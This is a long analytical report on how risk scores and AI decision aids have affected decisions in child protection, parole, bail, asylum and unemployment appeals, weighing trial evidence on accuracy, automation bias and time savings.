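High scores changed only two decisions. In one case, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, the team had planned to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

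Two changes amount to about 1 per cent of the reports, and a larger share of those that had a score. The fall in extreme harm in Larimer County also involved fewer than 1 per cent of the children whose teams had the tool. A score can matter without influencing most decisions if the rare changes concern the right families.

Larimer's teams also heard the score before they deliberated, while Douglas's teams formed a view first. Forming a view first protects the independence of the teams' judgement, but it may have made them reluctant to reopen the question. Neither trial varied the order, so this is only a possible reason why Douglas's scores changed so few decisions. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them.

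The recordings come from a larger trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. They estimated that the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5 per cent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. That is 36 seconds of a 12-minute discussion, or three minutes over a typical meeting with five reports. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

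Nobody knows whether the shorter discussions led to better or worse outcomes. The trial assigned the tool by team and day, so a family could have a score at one meeting and none at the next. Grimon and Mills point out that this design and disruption from the pandemic left the trial too small to detect effects on children.

### A default answer in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar score since 2016. A call screener and a supervisor make the decision there, so the evidence does not come from committees. The county's tool also sets a default decision for some cases. If a family scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16, the tool shows a "high-risk" label instead of the number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default,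 and in an early study they overrode about a quarter of the defaults to investigate.

Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's Department of Human Services. Afterwards, their decisions followed the scores more closely. This is progress only if the score is a good guide to who needs a visit, though the county treats it as progress. Larimer's teams seem to have improved without following the score.

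Other measures give mixed results. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Decisions to investigate became more accurate, though part of the gain faded, and decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. Both measures depend on what the agency does or hears about, unlike the hospital records in Larimer.

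Racial gaps in who was investigated narrowed. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared these cases with others that the tool did not affect. In figures the county quotes from an earlier draft, the gap between Black and White children in the highest-risk group fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison but weaker than a randomised trial, because something else could have changed for only one set of cases. These figures also don't show whether fewer children came to harm.

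During the first year in Allegheny, a software fault displayed the wrong score on some screens, which accidentally tested the screeners for automation bias. Their decisions matched the correct score more closely than the one they saw, which suggests that they were relying on the records and the allegation. The wrong scores may still have had some influence, but these screeners did not follow them blindly.

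That protection may depend on experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared workers on a child-abuse hotline and found that newer staff made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. The newer staff may have been right to use the score more, but learning the job with it may make them less able to notice when it is wrong.

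The county's review describes interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it. They did not know which facts it used or how much each one counted. Parents cannot challenge a score they don't know about, and Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, said in an article on the Pulitzer Center website that many people did not know the county used the tool.

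### A trial in which decisions followed the score

The results of the most recent randomised trial differed from Larimer's. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. When supervisors had a risk score, more of the highest-risk children received services or entered foster care, with little change for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened.

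In Larimer, by contrast, the teams did not direct more help to high scorers, and later reports did not fall significantly. Both trials therefore indicate that a score can improve decisions, but they differ on how. They also use different measures of success. Baron and colleagues count reports, and neighbours and teachers have fewer chances to report a family once the child is in foster care. Some of the fall in reports could therefore come from the placements, whether or not each child needed one.

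## What do parole boards and courts add?

The evidence for AI decision support is weaker from parole boards and courts than from the child-protection trials. Pennsylvania's parole board released slightly fewer prisoners when it had AI forecasts, and police later arrested fewer of the people it released, but the forecasts may not have been the reason. In a Wisconsin court, a risk score did not make a judge's decisions more accurate. The parole evidence comes mostly from committees at work, and the court evidence from officials deciding alone.

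### Forecasts for a parole board

In 2008, after two parolees shot and killed two police officers, Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the state's parole system. The state then focused more on predicting violence, and researchers built a forecasting tool for the parole board. Berk (2016), who had helped develop the tool, evaluated it in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*.

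For each prisoner, the tool predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. It used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. The board also saw whether the forecast's "reliability" was low, medium or high. Reliability measured how consistently the algorithm would repeat the forecast, which is easy to mistake for how likely the forecast was to be right.

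Staff introduced the forecasts gradually in the second half of 2012, and some arrived too late for the prisoner's interview. Berk could therefore compare cases in which the board had a forecast with those in which it did not. The two groups were similar in most respects, but 54 per cent of prisoners with forecasts were serving time for a violent offence, compared with 34 per cent of the others.

*An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016) reports that board members interviewed the prisoners with violent offences and received forecasts first. Staff called hearing examiners interviewed many of the other prisoners and began to use forecasts only in March 2013. So some of this evidence concerns examiners rather than the board. Berk worked from case records, which do not show what members said to each other about a forecast.

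Among 14,283 prisoners being considered for the first time, the board released 62 per cent when it had no forecast and 58 per cent when it had one. The table shows the share released when the forecast had high reliability.

| Current offence | Forecast | Released when the board had no forecast | Released when the board had the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent | Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
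| Non-violent | Other arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Non-violent | No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Violent | Violent arrest | 40% | 41% |
| Violent | Other arrest | 47% | 45% |
| Violent | No arrest | 58% | 60% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to release prisoners whom the tool classified as safe. Berk concludes that the overall pattern hardly changed, probably because the board already had other risk assessments that used much of the same information.

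The top row may be an exception. A board learns most from a forecast of violence when the prisoner's current offence was not violent, and in that row the release rate fell by 15 percentage points. However, Berk does not give the number of prisoners in each row or test whether the change is statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

He argues that the forecasts changed which prisoners the board released. He trained a model to imitate the board's decisions when it had forecasts, then applied the model to prisoners whose forecasts had come too late. The model predicted that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17 per cent of the prisoners it had released and released 48 per cent of those it had refused.

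This is weak evidence. The model's predictions differ from the board's decisions in 0.62 × 17 + 0.38 × 48 = 29 per cent of cases, but Berk's models of the board were right only about 70 per cent of the time, so we would expect about that much disagreement even if the forecasts had changed nothing.

### Fewer arrests after release

Berk also followed 10,381 people for two years after their release. He compared those released before the forecasts became available with those released after, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of an arrest (its probability divided by the probability of no arrest) fell by 34 per cent for violent crimes and 19 per cent for other crimes.

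Berk puts the odds of arrest just before the forecasts began at about 0.05 for violent crimes and 0.48 for others. Converted to percentages, his estimates mean police arrested about 35 per cent of parolees before the forecasts and 30 per cent afterwards. That would be a useful improvement if the forecasts caused it.

But it is hard to see how the forecasts could have caused this fall in arrests. Of every 100 prisoners it considered, the board released about 62 without forecasts, and police later arrested about 21 of them. With forecasts, it released about 58, and police later arrested about 17. If the only change was that the board kept four more people in prison, all four would have had to be people whom police would otherwise have arrested. The board could also have got this result by changing more of its decisions, keeping risky prisoners in and releasing safer ones instead, but its release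 decisions show little sign of that. Berk acknowledges that the fall may look too good to be true. He points out that the release figures come from the period when the forecasts were new, and the board may have used them more later.

The design also leaves room for other explanations. Berk compared people released at different times instead of assigning forecasts at random, so any other change in late 2012 that reduced arrests, such as a change in how officers supervised parolees, would look like an effect of the forecasts. He knew of no such change, but noted that supervision practices often change. When he allowed for a curved trend instead of a straight one, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too uncertain to rule out chance.

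The gradual introduction could have hidden part of a real effect, because some people in the "after" group had no forecast. Arrests after release also can't show how many prisoners the board refused but could safely have released. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* examines such refusals in New York by comparing the parole board's decisions with machine-learning predictions. It uses the algorithm to evaluate the board's decisions, so it does not test whether members decide better with an algorithm's advice.

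### When the score replaces the hearing

Louisiana's corrections department and university researchers developed a risk-scoring tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), about a decade ago to identify prisoners who needed counselling or training. The state's parole board began using its scores in 2018 as one factor among many. Since August 2024, only prisoners with a low-risk rating have been able to get a parole hearing, as ProPublica reported in 2025. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, though not all would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

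One of them was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger-management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, prison officials told him that his moderate rating made him ineligible.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. The prison warden told the board how hard Allen had worked to overcome his addictions, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

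The warden's evidence was the kind of information that a hearing can add, though one success does not show that the board was generally right to overrule the score. TIGER mostly uses facts about a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest and work history, and does not count rehabilitation in prison, so a prisoner cannot lower the score by changing. Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the new rule might violate the constitutional ban on increasing a sentence retroactively.

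Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that too many unrealistic applications were delaying the prisoners who most deserved release. However, the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023.

In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people, or 48 per cent. In his first two years it held 714 hearings and released 185, according to a later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News. At the earlier release rate, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. Fewer hearings account for about three-quarters of the fall in releases, and a lower release rate accounts for the rest.

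The score explains only part of the fall in hearings. The 2024 law also requires three years of good behaviour instead of one, and the number of eligible prisoners was already shrinking. The law's requirement that every panel member agree to a release helps explain the lower release rate, as does Landry's appointment of five of the seven board members.

These figures don't measure whether the score selects safer people than the board did. Before the law, 22 per cent of parolees reoffended within five years, compared with 40 per cent of people who served their full sentences. The board may have chosen well, or supervision after release may have helped reduce reoffending. In May 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) still described the board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

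### One judge, with and without a score

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The county combines these scores into a recommendation of bail or bond. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the tool's output in a random half of cases.

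Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of decision as errors: accepting a signature bond from someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring bail from someone who would not have committed one. Researchers cannot observe the second kind directly, as with the families nobody investigated.

The trial can still show whether the tool changed the number of these errors. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Researchers do not know the true number, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the tool. If the judge grants signature bonds to 50 of these people without the tool and 47 with it, three more face bail unnecessarily with the tool. The difference would still be three if the true number were 80.

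The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge had the tool, but neither type of error changed significantly. The extra agreement therefore seems to have caused about as many errors as it prevented.

Following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the algorithm alone performs worse than the judge, but across all cases their data clearly support this only if requiring unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as accepting a bond from someone who then commits a crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the overall result is unclear.

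The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model much less capable than current ones. Like the tool, it recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. A stronger model might do better, but it would still lack anything the judge learned in the courtroom.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final findings. Cash bail also doesn't always lead to jail, because some people pay and go free.

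Evidence on parole officers in Georgia is more favourable to human judgement. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines officers who could override an algorithm's recommendation on how closely to supervise a parolee. Fewer parolees reoffended when officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, and reoffending did not change significantly when they chose lighter supervision. The officers may have had information that the algorithm lacked, but closer supervision might have reduced reoffending regardless of who received it.

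### A recommendation as cover

An official who wrongly overrules a recommendation may get more blame than one who wrongly follows it. Officials then have a reason to follow a recommendation even when it seems wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe this in a mathematical model. A judge who cares only about making the right decision should detain someone if the chance of a new crime is higher than this threshold:

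threshold = cost of detaining wrongly ÷ (cost of detaining wrongly + cost of releasing wrongly)

Suppose that wrongly detaining someone does 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing someone does 3. The threshold for detention is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25 per cent. If the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge expects blame equivalent to 1 more unit for wrongly releasing someone against its advice, her threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 1) = 20 per cent. A judge who has taken the recommendation into account and still puts the risk at 22 per cent would now detain someone she thinks she should release.

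A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If judges are blamed less for a mistake when they follow the recommendation, the penalty for wrongly releasing someone might fall from 3 to 2, which raises the threshold to 1 ÷ 3 = 33 per cent. The judge would then release someone at 30 per cent risk. Albright (2023), cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they change how judges weigh risks. This is what we would expect if recommendations change the personal penalty for a mistake.

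Protection from blame could sometimes improve judges' decisions. A crime by someone a judge released can become a scandal, while few people hear about a prisoner who could safely have gone home. If this makes judges too cautious, a recommendation to release could bring their decisions closer to the public interest by giving them some protection from blame. But that protection would also encourage them to follow a mistaken recommendation to release.

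In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an algorithm sometimes improves decisions by giving no recommendation when it is unsure. Using data from Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues similarly estimate that the judge should see the tool's recommendation only in cases with many risk factors, though this would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

A committee may make this effect larger or smaller. Members can share the blame for overruling a recommendation, which might make them more willing than a judge to do so. But a unanimity rule can magnify a small increase in caution. Suppose each of three panel members would independently vote to release a prisoner 80 per cent of the time, and a high-risk score reduces this to 70 per cent. Under majority voting, the chance of release falls from 90 to 78 per cent. If all three must agree, it falls from 51 to 34 per cent.

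The possible 15-point fall in Pennsylvania, among prisoners with non-violent offences who were forecast to be violent, could reflect this kind of caution. It could equally mean that members had learned something useful about those prisoners, and Berk's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why did the child-protection teams gain more?

The difference comes partly from what the researchers measured. In Larimer County, they counted children's hospital visits, which could fall if decisions improved in any way. In Dane County, they measured whether the judge's decision matched what the arrested person would have done if released, so other benefits would not show up.

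The tools may also matter. Larimer's score summarised long records for busy teams, the Dane County tool used a short list of facts about each person, and Pennsylvania's board already had similar risk assessments. This explanation is only plausible, because the places also differed in many other ways.

A score can help without group discussion, since supervisors in Northampton County had no committee and still made better use of high scores. In Pennsylvania, scores brought no clear benefit even with a committee. Discussion may have contributed to the gains in Larimer, but the trial there could not test this.

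Incentives are the hardest explanation to test. Parole boards and judges face public anger when someone they release commits a serious crime, but child-protection teams also face it when a child they did not visit is harmed. None of these studies varied how much blame people faced for a mistake, so they cannot show whether fear of blame explains the different results.

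## When does a faster recommendation lead to a worse choice?

A faster recommendation makes decisions worse when it removes the time in which somebody would have caught a mistake. Whether the public is worse off overall depends on how many people are waiting for a decision and how much harm a wrong one does. The experiments and pilots on this question studied online volunteers, pathologists, asylum officials and the referees who hear unemployment appeals, all of whom decide alone, so applying the results to committees is an inference.

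### Where the minutes come from

A tool that lists a family's earlier reports in seconds saves a team from searching several databases. The team loses nothing if the list is complete. But if a report is missing, a social worker who reads only the list will not see it, though she might have found it by searching the records herself.

Software can also write the paper or the ruling, which may save hours. But officials who have to write out their reasons sometimes find that the reasons don't support the decision. A council that receives a finished draft ordinance within minutes may never test its reasoning this way.

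Ten minutes of discussion in a five-member committee takes fifty minutes of staff time, but it is also the best chance for a member to contribute a fact that nobody else knows. The teams in Larimer County discussed families for about as long with the risk score as without it, so their better results are not evidence that a committee can safely talk less.

A committee can also use the time it saves to decide more cases. This helps the people in the queue, but any errors the faster method introduces then affect more people.

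### Two hundred cases a month

Suppose a panel decides 200 cases a month, spends 30 minutes on each and gets 10 per cent wrong. With AI, it spends 20 minutes on each and gets 13 per cent wrong. These figures are invented, but an agency would need to know its own caseload, and its time per case and error rate with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI and a backlog | With AI and no backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
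| Hours worked | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Cases decided | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 180 | 261 | 174 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 39 | 26 |

With a backlog, the panel makes 81 more right decisions and 19 more wrong ones. Of the 19, 13 come from the 100 additional cases and six from the 200 cases that the panel would have decided anyway. The extra speed is worthwhile if:

81 × value of a right decision > 19 × cost of a wrong decision

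A wrong decision must therefore do less than 81 ÷ 19 = 4.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with leaving the case undecided that month. A council might accept this risk for parking permits, where a person who is wrongly refused can apply again. It is much harder to accept for asylum claims, where a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy looks better if the panel needs the extra speed only temporarily. Suppose 600 cases are waiting and 200 new ones arrive each month. Without AI, the queue never shrinks, and each new case waits about three months. With AI, the panel clears the queue in six months. It decides 1,800 cases in that time and makes 54 more errors than it would have made on the same cases at the slower pace. If it then goes back to 30 minutes per case, later applicants avoid the three-month wait with no further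 loss of accuracy.

If nobody is waiting, the panel saves 33 hours a month and makes six more errors. It could spend those hours on its 40 hardest cases, giving each 50 more minutes. That would improve its decisions overall only if the extra time prevented more than six errors.

The panel also has to check the AI's work. If checking takes five minutes per case, the panel can decide 240 cases a month instead of 300. The result then depends on what the check finds:

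- If it removes all the extra errors, the panel makes 36 more right decisions and four more wrong ones than without AI. Speed is worthwhile as long as an error costs less than nine times what a right decision is worth.
- If it finds nothing, the panel makes 29 more right decisions and 11 more wrong ones, and the limit falls to 2.6.

A check that finds no errors is worse than no check, because it takes time without lowering the error rate. In this example, five minutes of checking raises the limit above 4.3 only if it removes more than half of the extra errors. If checking takes ten minutes, the panel is back to 200 cases a month, and the AI is useful only if it makes the decisions more accurate.

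### What people do when they are hurried

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online volunteers to choose medicines for sick aliens. Volunteers saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules for treating them, so a careful person could always work out the answer. The best medicine scored one point, and a correct but less suitable one half a point. The AI's advice would have scored 70 per cent, because the researchers had made some of it wrong or second-best.

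Everyone worked for 20 minutes. Half of the participants saw two clocks, one counting down the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The table gives the results without the clocks and then with them.

| | Average score | Seconds per case | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice shown with the question | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
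| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's advice came with the question, time pressure made people much more likely to follow it when it was flawed. But their scores barely fell, probably because they also followed more of the good advice. People without AI did far worse under pressure.

The calculation for the invented panel also applies roughly to these volunteers. With advice shown alongside the question, an average participant could get through about 16 cases in 20 minutes without the clocks and 29 with them. That adds about 9.5 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so hurrying is worthwhile if an error does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Without AI, hurrying adds only 4.7 right answers and 8.6 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. AI therefore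 made hurrying much less harmful, though hurrying still added errors.

Hurrying can also make people ignore advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, though they tended to stick to their first answers. The effect of having less time to study the problem varied by task.

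The two results are compatible. Following the advice is the quickest way to finish when it arrives with the question, but once people have answered, keeping their answer is quicker.

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimating tumour cells saw the AI's estimate along with the image. They gave it a weight of 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, but those final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance.

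These experiments created time pressure with a countdown or a clock on the screen, which is not quite what a public panel faces. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, and the same is true of a parole board with a long list. An official with a long list can work late or postpone the hardest file, but participants in these experiments could do neither.

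### Making people wait for the advice

If time pressure makes people rely on advice, deliberately delaying the advice might make them think. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* and suggest that slower advice might be worthwhile for decisions such as parole.

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports a study in which people made simple visual judgements with help from an algorithm that responded at different speeds. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed a good one more and a bad one somewhat less. Interviews suggested that they often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

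This is better than just making people more cautious, which would have led them to reject good advice too. The delay may have worked because it gave people time to form their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

But a delay can also affect trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) found that people trusted slower algorithms less. The paper's explanation is that people see prediction as hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't take an algorithm's extra effort as a sign of quality. A more recent Neuroscience News report, *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, raises the opposite concern, that people may trust a slow system too much if they assume it has thought harder.

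A delay is therefore an unreliable safeguard by itself. The volunteers in Park and colleagues' experiments had little else to do while they waited, but an official with 20 more cases that afternoon might start the next one instead of thinking about the current one.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Few public bodies have measured both the time AI saves and the errors that come with using it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) tried to measure both for two tools that British asylum officials used in 2024.

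The first tool trialled summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. Officials who had the summaries reviewed each transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. The Home Office describes this as a 32 per cent saving, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Quality reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in both groups. The Home Office concludes that the tool did not affect the quality of decisions.

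That conclusion applies only to summaries that passed a check by technical specialists. During the pilot, the specialists checked every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or had missing information. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. The saving of 23 minutes does not count the specialists' time.

An agency that kept this check might lose most of the saving. With 9 per cent of cases going back to the old method, the average saving over all cases is 0.91 × 23 = 21 minutes. A specialist could easily take longer than 21 minutes to read a long transcript and find what is missing from the summary.

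An agency that dropped the check would have about 90 flawed summaries in every 1,000 cases. Nobody knows how many would change a decision. If one in five did, the tool would save 383 hours and cause 18 wrong decisions, or one for every 21 hours saved. Officials might notice many of the flaws, especially if they had conducted the interview themselves, but the pilot didn't test this because officials never worked with the rejected summaries.

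The pilot was also too small to detect a modest loss of quality. Reviewers would need to check about 1,800 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10 to 13 per cent, as in the invented panel. Officials logged only 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without them, and reviewers checked a sample of these. The officials recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose their units because the units were available.

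Twenty-six users answered a survey after the first phase. About three-quarters said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but fewer than half thought they contained the right amount of information. Nearly a quarter were not fully confident in them. In interviews, users said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people often don't notice this kind of influence, as in the experiment where groups unknowingly gave more weight to facts they all shared.

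The other tool searches the Home Office's notes on conditions in different countries and summarises what is relevant to a case. It saved more time, averaging 37 minutes per case, again with no visible change in quality. Users said its answers had enough information and references for 82 per cent of queries, and officials still had to consult the full note.

The designers left transcript references out of the interview summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said they saved little time because the references were missing. References may therefore save time as well as make errors easier to find, although the two tools did different jobs and the pilots did not compare them directly.

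The government was still using these small pilots as evidence in March 2026. When a member of parliament asked about the merits of using AI for asylum claims, the minister Alex Norris cited the pilots and their time savings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

### Unemployment rulings in five minutes

When people in Nevada appeal a decision about their unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state has paid for a Google tool that reads the transcript and documents, checks the law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve.

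Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. An AI-assisted ruling would therefore take about 15 to 35 minutes. The article reports that the process takes between ten minutes and several hours without AI.

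| Time for a ruling without AI | Time with AI and review | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 to 35 minutes | 5 to 25 minutes slower |
| 3 hours | 15 to 35 minutes | 145 to 165 minutes faster |

Officials had earlier told The Nevada Independent that a ruling took three hours on average, so the tool could save a lot of time. But the savings come from the long cases, and the tool wastes time on the simplest ones. The long cases are probably the complicated ones, where a draft is most likely to contain a mistake and a half-hour review is most likely to miss it.

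A referee may be able to save time with an AI-drafted ruling and still review it properly, because someone who has just heard the witnesses doesn't need to learn the case again, and reading a ruling is quicker than writing one. Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes the opposing view that the time savings will appear only if the review is very cursory. Whether 30 minutes is enough depends on how much of the three hours went on writing the ruling rather than deciding the case.

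The contract requires the AI to reach a decision that state workers judge correct in at least 90 per cent of cases. At that rate, referees could have to find 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. But referees may also disagree with each other. If two referees would decide one appeal in ten differently, the AI would be about as reliable as a colleague. To judge whether 90 per cent is high enough, the agency would need to give several referees the same past appeals and measure how often they agree.

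In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes fell short of this standard by citing the wrong law or failing to use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, who directs the agency, told The Nevada Independent that staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected.

The agency's published claims are more confident. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, says that the tool reduced turnaround time by up to 75 per cent and significantly improved consistency, but gives no error rate. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the agency had been testing the tool on old appeals and would start using it in the coming weeks. The 75 per cent figure is therefore very unlikely to describe rulings that claimants had received by 2025.

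The large pandemic backlog had also subsided by then, which makes Nevada more like the invented panel with no queue. Claimants could still benefit from faster rulings, since referees otherwise have up to 30 days after the hearing to issue one. The Nevada Independent's later opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* says the agency has now introduced the tool and claimants can't opt out.

### The cost of waiting

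Someone entitled to unemployment benefits may be unable to pay the rent while an appeal is pending, even if the eventual ruling is correct. An agency can't always shorten the wait by hiring more people. Carl Stanfield, the Nevada agency's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that appeals require specialists who know both state and federal law, and that the agency has a limited number of them (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). During a serious backlog, people may wait months for a ruling without AI.

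Overloaded people also make mistakes without AI. Under pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' volunteers scored 51 per cent without AI and 74 per cent when its advice came with the question. The second score was also higher than the 66 per cent they achieved with neither AI nor pressure. This is the strongest evidence here for fast recommendations, though it comes from puzzles in which every relevant fact was on the screen.

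For an overloaded panel, AI support should therefore be compared with how the panel decides now. If the invented panel had already responded to its backlog by cutting each case to 20 minutes without AI, and its error rate had risen to 18 per cent, it would make 54 errors in 300 cases. With AI and the same 20 minutes it would make 39, so the tool would improve accuracy without changing the speed. However, these experiments concern hurried people, and tired people may behave differently.

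AI can shorten a queue only if it speeds up the step that is holding cases back. Nevada's Occupational Safety and Health Review Board, which hears workplace safety disputes, had 133 cases pending in 2026, the oldest from 2018, according to KTNV's *Nevada OSHA making changes to address case backlog* (2026). The board could not meet during parts of 2025 because its labour representative was unavailable, and faster case summaries would not have changed that.

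The board plans to reduce the backlog by scheduling hearings further ahead, taking the oldest cases first and moving administrative business to separate meetings. Officials also now require an early settlement meeting with the employer so that fewer cases reach the board. None of these measures requires members to spend less time on a case.

### When speed costs quality

A shorter discussion probably cuts the chance of hearing a fact by the largest proportion when only one member knows it. In the earlier five-member example, if members are equally likely to speak up at any point, halving the discussion cuts the chance of hearing a fact known to one member by nearly half, from 30 to 16 per cent. The chance of hearing a fact known to all five falls by less than a third, from 83 to 59 per cent. This is an inference from the hidden-profile experiments, which did not test AI that shortens meetings.

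A fast summary is also risky when readers cannot detect its errors without checking the source. A summary that omits an applicant's account of being tortured can read as smoothly as one that includes it. The Home Office pilot is direct evidence that such tools leave things out, but not that the omissions lead to wrong decisions. The applicant is the person most likely to notice an omission, but according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law website, the Home Office does not share the tools' output with asylum seekers or, as the opinion's authors understand it, tell them that it is using AI.

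Hard cases need more time than an average time saving suggests. Swaroop and colleagues separately analysed the half of their hurried participants who most often followed flawed advice. On hard puzzles, these people scored 55 per cent when the advice came with the question and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it, which took longer. On easy puzzles, the slower method made little difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that an agency could save time on routine cases and keep the slower method for difficult ones.

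Unusual cases may carry the same risk, though this is an inference. Software may make more mistakes with a rare language or an uncommon kind of claim, and an official in a hurry is less likely to notice that a case is unusual. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign group's paper, points out that the 9 per cent error rate for asylum summaries is not broken down by nationality or language. The rate could be much higher for a small group of applicants.

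Speed is easier to justify when someone can correct a mistake before it does much harm. Suppose an error by the invented panel does six times as much harm as a right decision does good. That ratio is above the limit of 4.3, so the panel should not speed up. If appeals corrected half of the errors quickly, with little harm or expense, the average harm would fall to about three times the benefit, and speeding up would be worthwhile. But Nevada's appeals offer limited protection. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a district court there cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, and that objections to wrong rulings could create a new backlog. Neither pilot measured how much reversibility matters, so this argument rests on arithmetic and legal rules.

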